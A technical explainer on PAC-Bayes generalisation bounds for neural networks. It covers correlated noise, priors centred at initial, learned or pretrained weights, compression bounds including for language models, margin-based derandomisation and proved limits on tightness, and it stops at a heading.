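Independent noise can make the divergence much larger than necessary, because weights often affect the output jointly. Suppose a network's output depends on 100 weights only through their sum, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, and the network tolerates a standard deviation of 0.1 in the sum. With independent noise, each weight can have a standard deviation of only 0.01, which adds 4.1 per weight to the divergence, or 410 in total. If the noise can be correlated, increases in some weights can offset decreases in others. Only the direction that changes the sum then needs a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise in the other 99 directions can be as wide as the prior, so the divergence falls to 4.1.

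Dziugaite and Roy pointed out that highly dependent weights restrict the size of the region their method can use, and suggested finding small groups of such weights and fitting the correlations within each group.

Correlating the noise across weights lowers the divergence in the example because each weight can then have much larger noise, nearly 1 instead of 0.01. If each weight's noise scale stays the same, correlation only narrows the posterior, which raises the divergence. This is consistent with *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which uses a Gaussian posterior with correlated weights and proves that the divergence rises with the correlation.

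A full covariance for a million weights has about 500 billion separate entries, so researchers use restricted forms. Pitas allowed correlations only among the weights that feed the same unit. At low to medium training error, this improved the MNIST bounds by 8.2% with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two, compared with the diagonal form that benefited from the forbidden prior. These gains are modest, and each run took 25 to 33 hours. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) uses independent noise along directions taken from each layer's matrix of second derivatives instead of along individual weights. *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) reports that capturing correlations among the weights improves the bound, and modelling non-linear dependence improves it further.

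Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, solve for the posterior covariance instead of assuming it. They describe the network by a sensitivity matrix, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the weights. Their upper limit on the divergence is smallest when the posterior variance in a direction with sensitivity a is the prior's variance divided by 1 + c·a². Here c grows with the size of the weights and falls as the network classifies its training examples by a wider margin. Directions that do not affect the output keep the prior's full variance. If c·a² is 99, the standard deviation falls to a tenth of the prior's.

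The choice of sensitivity matrix determines how the bound grows with the number of units per layer, h. With a diagonal matrix, the complexity contains a factor of h², which is worse for wide networks than the factor of roughly h·ln h in an earlier bound with equal noise everywhere. With a low-rank matrix, the factor is K, the number of classes. For layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the three factors are 1,000,000, about 7,000 and 10.

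However, the low-rank result requires the matrix to limit the change in output for every possible input. This is demanding because the few directions that matter for one image will generally differ from those that matter for another. Yi and colleagues state that each bound holds for networks whose response to perturbations fits the chosen matrix, and that other networks must use the diagonal form.

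*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) builds a similar covariance from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is roughly r/m times a logarithm, where r is the number of directions that affect the outputs, so it no longer scales with the total number of weights. But r can be as large as 500,000 for a Jacobian over 50,000 training images with ten outputs each. The bound is therefore useful only if the outputs barely respond to most of these directions, and in that case it is better to compute a sharper version in which each direction contributes according to how strongly the outputs respond to it.

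## Why measure distance from the initial weights rather than from zero?

The divergence grows with the distance between the trained weights and the prior's centre, so a good centre lies close to where training will end. The theorem allows any centre that the user fixes before seeing the data. Langford and Caruana used zero. The random initial weights w₀ also qualify because they don't depend on the training data, and the bound holds for whichever w₀ is drawn. Someone who tries 100 random starts and keeps the best has used 100 priors, so the union bound adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the divergence.

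Measuring distance from zero can make the bound much looser. In the earlier example, training moved a network's million weights a distance of D = 10, and the noise scale was 0.05. Suppose the initial weights w₀ had a standard deviation of 0.04, which gives them a Euclidean length of 40. If training moves the weights in a direction unrelated to w₀, their squared distance from zero is about 1,600 + 100 = 1,700, compared with 100 from w₀. With the best prior width, centring the prior at zero instead of w₀ raises the divergence from 19,600 to about 259,000. The complexity term rises from 0.44 to 1.61, which makes the bound vacuous.

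### Interchangeable hidden units

Dziugaite and Roy justified measuring distance from the initial weights w₀ with a symmetry argument. If two hidden units in the same layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and each is a different point in weight space. An ideal bound would compare distributions over functions, so it would not distinguish between these points.

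One step towards that ideal is to spread the posterior evenly over all the reordered copies of itself. Call the resulting mixture Q*. It has the same training error as Q, because every copy computes the same functions. If reordering the units leaves the prior unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian centred at zero, then

KL(Q*‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q*).

The saving, KL(Q‖Q*), is never negative, and with N orderings it is at most ln N, because Q is one of N equally weighted parts of Q*, so the density of Q* is everywhere at least 1/N times that of Q. For a layer of 600 units, N = 600! and the saving is at most about 3,242.

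Calculating the saving exactly would require the density of a mixture with 600! components, and Dziugaite and Roy found no useful lower limit for it. They relied instead on the random initialisation, which gives each hidden unit different starting weights because units with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. If training moves the weights only a short way, each unit ends near its starting point, and a prior centred at w₀ already has the units in the right order. They obtained much better bounds with this prior than with one centred at zero, which agrees with Pitas's later tests on MNIST.

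Reordering can account for only a small part of the improvement, however. If the million-weight network has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, accounting for symmetry reduces the divergence by at most about 5,900, whereas moving the centre to w₀ reduces it by about 240,000. Most of the improvement comes from removing the contribution of the random initial values, which a prior centred at zero includes in the divergence even though they contain no information about the training data.

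### What happens as networks get wider

The difference between the two distances increases with the width of the network. Under the standard initialisation, a typical weight in a network with H units per hidden layer has a size of about 1/√H, so a matrix of H² weights between two hidden layers has an initial length of about √H. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four such hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that the distance from initialisation mostly stayed constant or even fell as H grew, with a slight logarithmic rise at some very large widths. Making the layers four times wider therefore roughly doubles the distance from zero, while D hardly changes.

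Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that size measured from zero is misleading for an untrained network. Its weights do not depend on the data, so its training and test errors are nearly equal at any width H. Its distance from initialisation is zero, but the product of the squared lengths of its weight matrices grows at least as fast as H^(L−2), where L is the number of layers.

The distance D from initialisation also depends on the data. It increased with the share of random labels, more steeply for larger training sets, so memorising labels moves the weights further. Even with true labels, D grew with the number of training examples m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4, which weakens the benefit of extra data. If the noise scale stays the same, the complexity term is proportional to D/√m. With 100 times more data, the term would shrink by a factor of 10 if D were constant, but at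 the measured rates it shrinks only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2.

The bound depends on the width H even when D, the distance from the initial weights w₀, is constant. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, using D instead of the distance from zero tightens an existing PAC-Bayes bound by a factor of √H, but the result still grows with H. One reason is that noise of scale σ in an H × H matrix can stretch a signal by up to about 2σ√H, so a worst-case analysis must reduce σ as the layers widen. For networks with linear units, they proved a complexity bound that depends on D but not on width. They left open whether the same holds for ReLU networks, and why gradient descent stays so close to w₀. A short distance is also not a reliable sign of good generalisation, since D alone ranks trained networks badly.

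### Learning the centre from part of the data

The initial weights are a better centre than zero, but they may not be the best one. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for a Gaussian prior of fixed width, the average divergence is smallest when the centre is the average of the trained weights over all the training sets the source might have produced, with the initial weights and other random choices held fixed. Movement that every training set would cause then adds nothing to the divergence, leaving only the variation in the trained weights from one training set to another.

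Nobody can compute this average without knowing the data source, but training on part of the data gives an approximation. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed priors learned from data in 2007. The user trains on some of the examples, centres the prior P₁ on the resulting weights, and evaluates the bound on the remaining m₂ examples. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states it, with r₂(Q) for the error on those remaining examples, the bound becomes

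kl( r₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√m₂/δ) ) / m₂.

The proof still works because the remaining examples are independent of P₁, so for them P₁ is a prior fixed in advance. As before, the posterior may depend on every example, including those in the first part.

The drawback is that the divergence is now divided by m₂ instead of m. If half of the examples are used for the prior, the bound improves only if the divergence falls by more than half. In the example with equal noise scales, the distance to the centre would have to fall from 10 to below 7.1.

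Whether this happens depends on how strongly the first examples determine the final weights. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a case of strong dependence, in which a linear classifier learns from 100 examples with 1,000 inputs of pure noise, using a step size of 1/t on the t-th example. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the noise variance that the data add to the weights. Even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, but without the sample, gives an average bound above 100%. A prior that also uses the first 24 examples gives about 15%.

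They found a similar effect in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent on MNIST. They centred the prior on the weights from a run on part of the data, starting from the same initial weights and using the same first batches as the full run. Their best bound was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier one. The bound was looser when they trained to a lower training error, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways that the shorter run did not predict.

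The improvement is larger when training minimises the bound itself. For a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, a prior centred at w₀ gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. When 70% of the data was used to choose the prior, the error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 (a convolutional network with about 270,000 weights) had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, whereas ordinary training of the same architecture gives an error of about 16%.

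*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports results for larger networks. The table shows the results for one of its training objectives, with a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 15-layer one with about 13 million weights on CIFAR-10.

| Data set | Share of data in the prior | Test error at the prior's centre | Test error of the noisy network | Bound | Divergence per example |
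|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% | 0.1039 |
| MNIST | 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 16.88% | 16.68% | 21.74% | 0.0053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 14.90% | 14.63% | 18.06% | 0.0028 |

One can also learn the prior from all the data. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), also by Dziugaite and Roy, proves a bound for priors that hardly depend on any single example, a property called differential privacy, but the bound is loosened by a correction term. So far, such bounds have been much looser than those obtained by splitting the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the tightest on MNIST was 21%, for a network with a 12% test error. By splitting the data, they obtained a bound of 2.8% for the same architecture, with a test error of 2.0%. They add that the privacy guarantee applied only to the limiting distribution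 of the training algorithm, so it did not strictly cover a run of finite length.

### An explanation or a held-out test?

In the table, the divergence almost disappears when the prior is trained on data. On MNIST it is about 3 in total, so the posterior barely differs from the prior, and the two have the same test error. Nearly all the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes bound was used.

An ordinary held-out test would have given at least as tight a bound. Suppose the network at the prior's centre also misclassifies 1.04% of the 30,000 MNIST examples not used to train it. The binomial calculation for a single fixed classifier, with the same δ of 0.025, then bounds its test error at about 1.2%, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%. For CIFAR-10 with 70% of the data used for the prior, the same calculation gives about 15.7%, compared with 18.06%.

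For this reason, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) leave learned priors out of *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, learning the prior amounts to a train–test split with extra machinery. With a prior centred on random weights, their best bound on CIFAR-10 was 73.8%, for a network of only 9,946 weights. They doubt that PAC-Bayes in its current form can explain why deep learning works.

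Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a held-out test is better for anyone who only wants a tight limit on the error, but they want to understand the training algorithm. A held-out test shows that a network generalises but not why, and it does not work for a network that has trained on the held-out examples. A PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior can apply to such a network. It is tight only if the data not used to learn the prior change the weights little relative to the noise scale, so a tight bound is evidence that training is stable, which is a possible reason for good generalisation.

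This defence is convincing when the prior uses a small part of the data and the posterior then learns much more. It is weak for the results in the table, where the posterior improves on the prior by at most 0.27 percentage points. Stability after the prior stage does not explain why the network at the prior's centre generalises. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) likewise concludes that PAC-Bayes needs more theoretical insight into which predictors generalise before it can explain generalisation.

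Bounds that avoid learned priors are also disputed. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) attributes generalisation to how well trained networks compress. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, replies that the divergence in these bounds hardly changes with the number of training examples. It also objects that compression raises the training error, so a tight bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than why the original network generalises.

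### Pretrained weights as the centre

Many networks now start from weights already trained on a large general data set and are then fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular task. The pretrained weights are the natural centre for the prior. This choice is valid if the examples used to evaluate the bound played no part in pretraining, which can be hard to check when the pretraining data come from the open web. With this prior, the bound concerns only what fine-tuning changed, so a small divergence does not explain the abilities of the pretrained network.

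*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses this prior for models that process images and text. With equal noise scales, the divergence is again the squared distance divided by 2σ², now measured from the pretrained weights. The paper also applies the formula to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices to a weight matrix. If the prior is centred at zero for both A and B, the divergence is the sum of all their squared entries divided by 2σ². The paper equates this sum with the squared size of BA, which is not true in general. If A and B are both the single number 2, the sum is 8 and the squared product is 16. LoRA also usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so by the argument for w₀, the prior for A may be better centred on those random values.

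*FragileFlow* (2026) allows the prior and posterior to have different noise scales, so a badly chosen prior width again adds to the divergence for every trained weight. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 8 trains 65,536. A prior that is 10% too wide adds about 143,000 to the divergence for full fine-tuning and about 560 for LoRA.

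*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates the prior's width before fine-tuning, but its goal is well-calibrated confidence in the model's answers, not an error bound. Training with the estimated prior improved calibration. It reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets, where it kept the model close to its pretrained state, but had little effect on accuracy with about a thousand examples or more.

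*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models that learn from automatically checked answers. LoRA still trains too many weights for the paper's compression bounds, so the paper uses TinyLoRA, a more extreme variant that builds the whole update from fixed random matrices and a few trainable numbers, sometimes only one. With a uniform prior over the values of a single 32-bit number, the divergence is 22, however large the frozen network is.

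## How strong a guarantee do these bounds give for real networks?

A tight bound is harder to get with a prior fixed before any training than with one learned from data, because the divergence must then account for everything the network learned. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2002), obtained useful bounds with a fixed prior, but only for networks with two hidden units trained on 100 or 200 examples.

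They measured how much noise each weight of a trained network could tolerate. For one weight at a time, with the others fixed, they searched for the noise variance that raised the training error by a chosen amount, such as 1 percentage point. Adding noise to all the weights at once raises the error more, so they then multiplied every variance by a common factor that brought the total rise back to the chosen amount. The result is a Gaussian posterior with a separate noise scale for each weight.

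Langford and Caruana (2001) computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random noise added to their weights. They used a synthetic task, where only one of 25 inputs carried information about the label, and ADULT, a standard benchmark. Both bounds were non-vacuous, and they were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the best available bound for a network without the noise. On ADULT, noise that raised the training error by 1 point raised the test error by only about half a point. As training went on, the bound fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks. The test error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic task and 18,000 on ADULT, so the bound was only a rough guide to when overfitting began.

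The method of testing weights one by one does not carry over to large networks. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has a negligible effect on the training error, so these tests give little information about the weights' relative sensitivity.

### Gradient descent on the bound

Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to optimise all the noise scales together. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers in the ordinary way, for 20 passes through the data.

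A second stage of training then minimised the square-root form of the bound, using the logistic loss in place of the training error. Each of its 200,000 steps drew fresh noise, computed the gradient, and adjusted the posterior's centre, the posterior's variance for each weight, and the prior's variance. The prior's centre stayed at w₀.

The second stage moves the centre of the posterior, so the bound applies to a noisy network near the originally trained one. To check how near, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 sets of weights from the final posterior. For every network trained on true labels, the originally trained weights were closer to the centre than any of the draws, with distance measured in units of the noise scales.

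| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | KL(Q‖P) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
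| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

All the bounds for true labels are far below the 50% error of a coin toss, although the networks have 6 to 43 times as many weights as training images. But the bounds are about five times the noisy networks' actual test error, and a held-out test gives a limit of about 3%. The divergence rises slowly with network size, by about two-thirds for five times as many weights. The bound does not identify which networks have lower test error. The network with a single layer of 600 units has the lowest bound and shares the highest test error, while the three-layer network has the lowest test error and the second-highest bound.

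On random labels the divergence is 39 times larger, and the complexity term alone is 135%. No valid bound could be much below 50%, since each label is equally likely to be either class. In principle the optimiser could have come close to 50% by widening the posterior back towards the prior, which would give a training error near 50% and almost no divergence, but it stopped at a training error of 11.2%.

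Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated a rival bound based on the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and sums the products. For a network of 600 hidden units, that bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stuck at about 20% or 30%.

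### Where the 16.1% comes from

The divergence and the noisy network's training error are enough to reproduce the bound for the 600-unit network. Dziugaite and Roy used δ = 0.025 and the list of prior variances described earlier. If the final prior variance was close to its starting value of e^(−6), its place on the list adds about 12 to the divergence, and the term ln(π²m/(6δ)) adds 15. Other places on the list would change the sum by only a few units. The right-hand side of the kl form is therefore

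c = (5,144 + 12 + 15) / 54,999 = 0.0940.

The limit is the value of p at which kl(0.028‖p) reaches 0.0940. At p = 0.161 the two parts of the divergence are

0.028 · ln(0.028/0.161) = −0.0490 and 0.972 · ln(0.972/0.839) = 0.1430,

which add up to 0.0940. The square-root form gives 0.028 + √(0.0940/2) = 0.245, or 24.5%, so the kl form removes more than 8 points without any change to the network. The limit holds with probability 96.5%, because estimating the noisy training error from a finite number of draws uses up another 1%.

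If the noisy network had made no training errors at the same divergence, the bound would have been 9.0%. About 7 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the training errors that the noise causes. Less noise would reduce these errors but raise the divergence, and the optimiser has already balanced the two. With the training error at 2.8%, a bound of 5% would require a divergence of about 300 instead of 5,144.

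### Compressed networks

A prior can also give positive probability to individual networks, as in Langford's scheme of unequal shares. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) builds such a prior from a compression scheme. If the scheme describes a network in b bits, the prior gives that network a probability of roughly 2^(−b). A posterior concentrated on the network then has a divergence of about b · ln 2 from the prior, so trained networks that compress better have smaller divergences.

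Zhou et al. (2019) started with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on all ten MNIST classes. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to a small set of shared values, which compressed the network's description to 8.1 KiB. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, with a standard deviation of 5% of the range of weights in each filter. The noise hardly affected the predictions, so the description was more precise than necessary, and their PAC-Bayes theorem allowed them to subtract 1.88 KiB from its length.

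The remaining 6.23 KiB corresponds to a divergence of about 35,400, or 0.59 per training image. This divergence alone gives a limit of about 45% in the kl form, close to the reported 46%. Dziugaite and Roy's divergence was about seven times smaller, but they used an easier problem and trained the network on the bound.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed a version of MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, to an effective 350 KiB. The KL divergence is about 2.0 million nats, or 1.55 per training photograph, and the noisy network misclassifies 35% of those photographs. Putting 1.55 and 35% into the kl form of the bound limits the error on new photographs to 96.5%, matching the reported limit. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, but it was very weak, since random guessing among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a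 network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a tight bound if it compressed to about 30 KiB.

Noise tolerance plays a smaller part here than in Dziugaite and Roy's bound. It reduces the compressed size by just under a quarter on both data sets, and pruning and rounding account for the rest of the compression.

The 2022 paper *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, adds no noise to the weights. They write the weights as w₀ + Pv, where P is a fixed random matrix and v is a much shorter list of numbers, and train only v. They then round its entries to a few learned values and encode the result, shrinking LeNet-5 to 0.38 KB. The posterior puts all its probability on this one network, so the bound contains no noise scale or expected sharpness. Tolerance to disturbance still helps indirectly, because coarse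 rounding works only if it leaves the predictions largely unchanged, but the bound no longer measures how flat the loss is around the trained weights.

The following bounds all use priors that do not depend on the training data. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Bound | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
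|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 21.7% | 49.1% | 90.0% | 100% | none |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 32.8% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |

Gaussian bounds have not caught up since: the 73.8% that García-Pérez and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 in 2025 is still well above 58.2%.

Compression reduces accuracy, most visibly on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues compressed an ImageNet network to 46.3 KB, which gives a divergence of about 0.2 per training image. Their upper bound on its test error is 93.5%, and the kl form of the bound then implies that the compressed network misclassifies about 73% of its training images. The guarantee covers this weak network, and how it relates to the uncompressed original is an open question.

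These bounds depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound on the error was 100%, whatever the length of v. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels being related, lost their advantage over fully connected ones. The best MNIST bounds were similar whether training used small random batches (11.55%) or the whole data set at each step (11.20%). But the bounds favour models with fewer weights, while larger models tend to generalise better in practice.

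### Language models

The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the next token (a word or part of a word). This loss has no upper limit, so the standard theorem does not apply to it. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues limit the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small uniform probability over the whole vocabulary. If the uniform part has a weight of 10% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 0.000002, and the loss cannot exceed about 18.9 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound is informative only if it is below that.

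Combining LoRA with training in a random subspace compressed the models enough to give the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion weights. The TinyLoRA bounds described earlier take the same idea further. None of these bounds depends on how much Gaussian noise the weights tolerate, so they are not evidence that flatness explains why language models generalise.

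### From the noisy network to the trained one

Gaussian bounds measure noise tolerance, but they apply to the network with noisy weights, while people use the weights at the centre of the Gaussian. A partial remedy is to draw the weights once and keep them, using a bound like the one from Alquier mentioned earlier. In one set of results, *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) reports a test error of about 1.2% for networks drawn this way, with bounds between 1.8% and 1.9%. The divergences in those results are about 1 or less, so the priors must already have been close to the final networks. Even then, the guarantee is for randomly drawn weights and can fail for an unlucky draw.

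Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach the centre itself by using margins. A network's margin on an example is its output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, so a negative margin means a mistake. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network then satisfies

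test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4·√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

The proof compares margins before and after the noise. A margin is a difference between two outputs, so noise of this kind changes it by less than γ/2. This means the noisy network's margin is below γ/2 wherever the trained network makes a mistake, and above γ/2 wherever the trained network's margin is above γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to noisy networks at a margin of γ/2 therefore limits the trained network's test error in terms of its own training margins. The posterior has to exclude the noise draws that change the outputs too much, but these have a probability of at most one half, so excluding them at most roughly doubles the divergence.

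It remains to find out how much noise satisfies the condition. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a ReLU network with L layers, the output can change by at most

e · B · (product of the layers' spectral norms) · (sum over layers of the noise matrix's spectral norm divided by the weight matrix's),

where B is the largest length of an input and the noise in each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/L of the weights'. If all layers have spectral norm β and at most h units, the condition holds for a noise scale of

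σ = γ / ( 42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h · ln(4hL)) ).

The formula gives a tiny noise scale σ for realistic networks. With three layers of up to 600 units, β = 2, inputs of length 10 and a margin of 10, σ is about 0.000027. If the weights have a total length of 20, the ratio of distance to noise scale is about 740,000. With 50,000 examples, a ratio of about 447 is already enough to make the ordinary square-root bound vacuous. σ is so small because the formula has to allow for the worst input and for every layer stretching the signal as far as it can. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bound is much tighter.

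Nagarajan and Kolter avoid the product of spectral norms in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (2019). They measure how the network's layers respond to noise on the training examples, and prove that the same properties carry over to new examples. Their guarantee covers the original network, without added noise or compression. It assumes that no hidden unit's input is too close to zero on the training data. This is a strong assumption, because a ReLU whose input is close to zero can switch on or off under a small disturbance.

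Margins tie a guarantee to classification, and gradient descent cannot minimise the margin loss directly. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work with the loss instead. They prove that, to move from the noisy network to its centre, one has to add exactly one term to the PAC-Bayes bound. In terms of expected sharpness, measured here on the loss, it gives

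test loss at w ≤ training loss at w + complexity term + (expected sharpness on the training data − expected sharpness on new data).

The last bracket is large only if noise raises the loss much more on the training examples than on new ones. Foret and colleagues assume that noise does not lower the test error on average. If we assume the same of the test loss, the sharpness on new data cannot be negative, and dropping it gives a simpler but larger limit.

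Lemire Paquin and colleagues do not make that assumption. They bound the bracket using the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, so measures of flatness enter the bound directly. All the extra terms shrink to zero as the number of examples grows, unlike the leftover term in an earlier margin-based method. The result requires both the loss and the network to be smooth, so it covers linear predictors and networks with smooth units but not standard ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

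### Proved limits on tightness

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that better proof techniques alone cannot fix the looseness of a large family of bounds. The paper calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the test error for every learning algorithm and every data source. No bound that depends only on the training set, the trained classifier and the class of possible classifiers can be uniformly tight when the class is large relative to the number of examples.

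The proof constructs two situations in which the bound has the same inputs but the test errors differ. It uses V points that the class can label in every possible way, with the true labelling chosen at random. One learner happens always to choose the true labelling, so its test error is zero. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training set, so it is wrong on about half of the points outside that set. Both learners have zero training error, and either could have produced the given classifier. A bound computed only from the classifier and the data must have the same value in both cases, so it is badly wrong in at least one of them.

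If V equals the number of weights in Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, 471,000, then 55,000 training images leave at least 88% of the points unseen, and the second learner's test error is about 44%. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least 22 percentage points for one of the two learners. In general, the unavoidable error with m training examples is (V − m)/(4V), which is one eighth when m = V/2.

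The proof assumes that every labelling of the images is equally plausible, and it allows any learning algorithm. It does not imply that a bound is loose for a particular network trained on real photographs, so it is compatible with a non-vacuous bound on MNIST. Gastpar and colleagues include PAC-Bayes flatness measures among the bounds that the theorem affects, but they accept that others may disagree, and they note that such measures might work well for networks trained only by stochastic gradient descent from a random start.

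Gastpar and colleagues' second result covers estimates that may use a complete description of the learning algorithm. If an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no such estimate of its test error can be accurate for all data sources. One example uses linear functions with 11 possible labels and learners that favour a subset of these functions. Such a learner either finds the right function or mislabels 10 of every 11 inputs, and it is often impossible to tell which from the training data. With probability at least 0.4, any estimate is off by about 45 percentage points. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound for a large network must state which data sources or algorithms it is meant for.

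*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that the framework itself can fail on a very simple learning problem. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the label is −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. Any learner that picks a threshold consistent with the data needs fewer than 50 examples to reach a test error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large n is. Yet for every learning algorithm, sample size and limit on the divergence, there is a value of n and a data source for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds that limit or the noisy classifier's test error is above 25%. This holds even if the prior depends on the data source.

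A good learner's predictions must switch from −1 to +1 somewhere near the boundary in its sample. As the sample varies, the switch can occur in so many places that no single prior can give enough weight to all of them. The published NeurIPS review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) includes the objection that the paper uses a version of the bound that is far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's kl form can fail too. This follows because their theorem shows that the divergence itself is large.

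The hard data source depends on the algorithm, so the order in which the two are chosen matters. With a known input distribution, a learner can restrict itself to about 1/ε well-placed thresholds and still reach a test error of ε. A prior spread evenly over these thresholds gives a divergence of only about ln(1/ε).

The theorem also gives a meaningful limit only when n is enormous. Its lower limit on the divergence depends on the logarithm of n taken m times, divided by (10m/γ)^(3m), where γ is a constant such as 1/4. With only two examples (m = 2), the divisor is already 262 billion. A standard 64-bit number can take 2^64 values, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^64 taken twice is 6, so the theorem places no real restriction on a computer's inputs. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on n perhaps the biggest caveat. Their result leaves open whether PAC-Bayes can handle thresholds with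 a number of examples that grows like log* n, which is how many times you must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. For n = 2^64, log* n is 5.

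## How does the noise scale become a sharpness score?

A bound that is too loose to guarantee anything may still help predict which of two networks will generalise better. Researchers therefore compare networks using the part of the bound that varies between them. This part is called a PAC-Bayes sharpness score, and it depends on how much noise the weights tolerate and, in some versions, on how far training moved them.

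### Flat minima before PAC-Bayes

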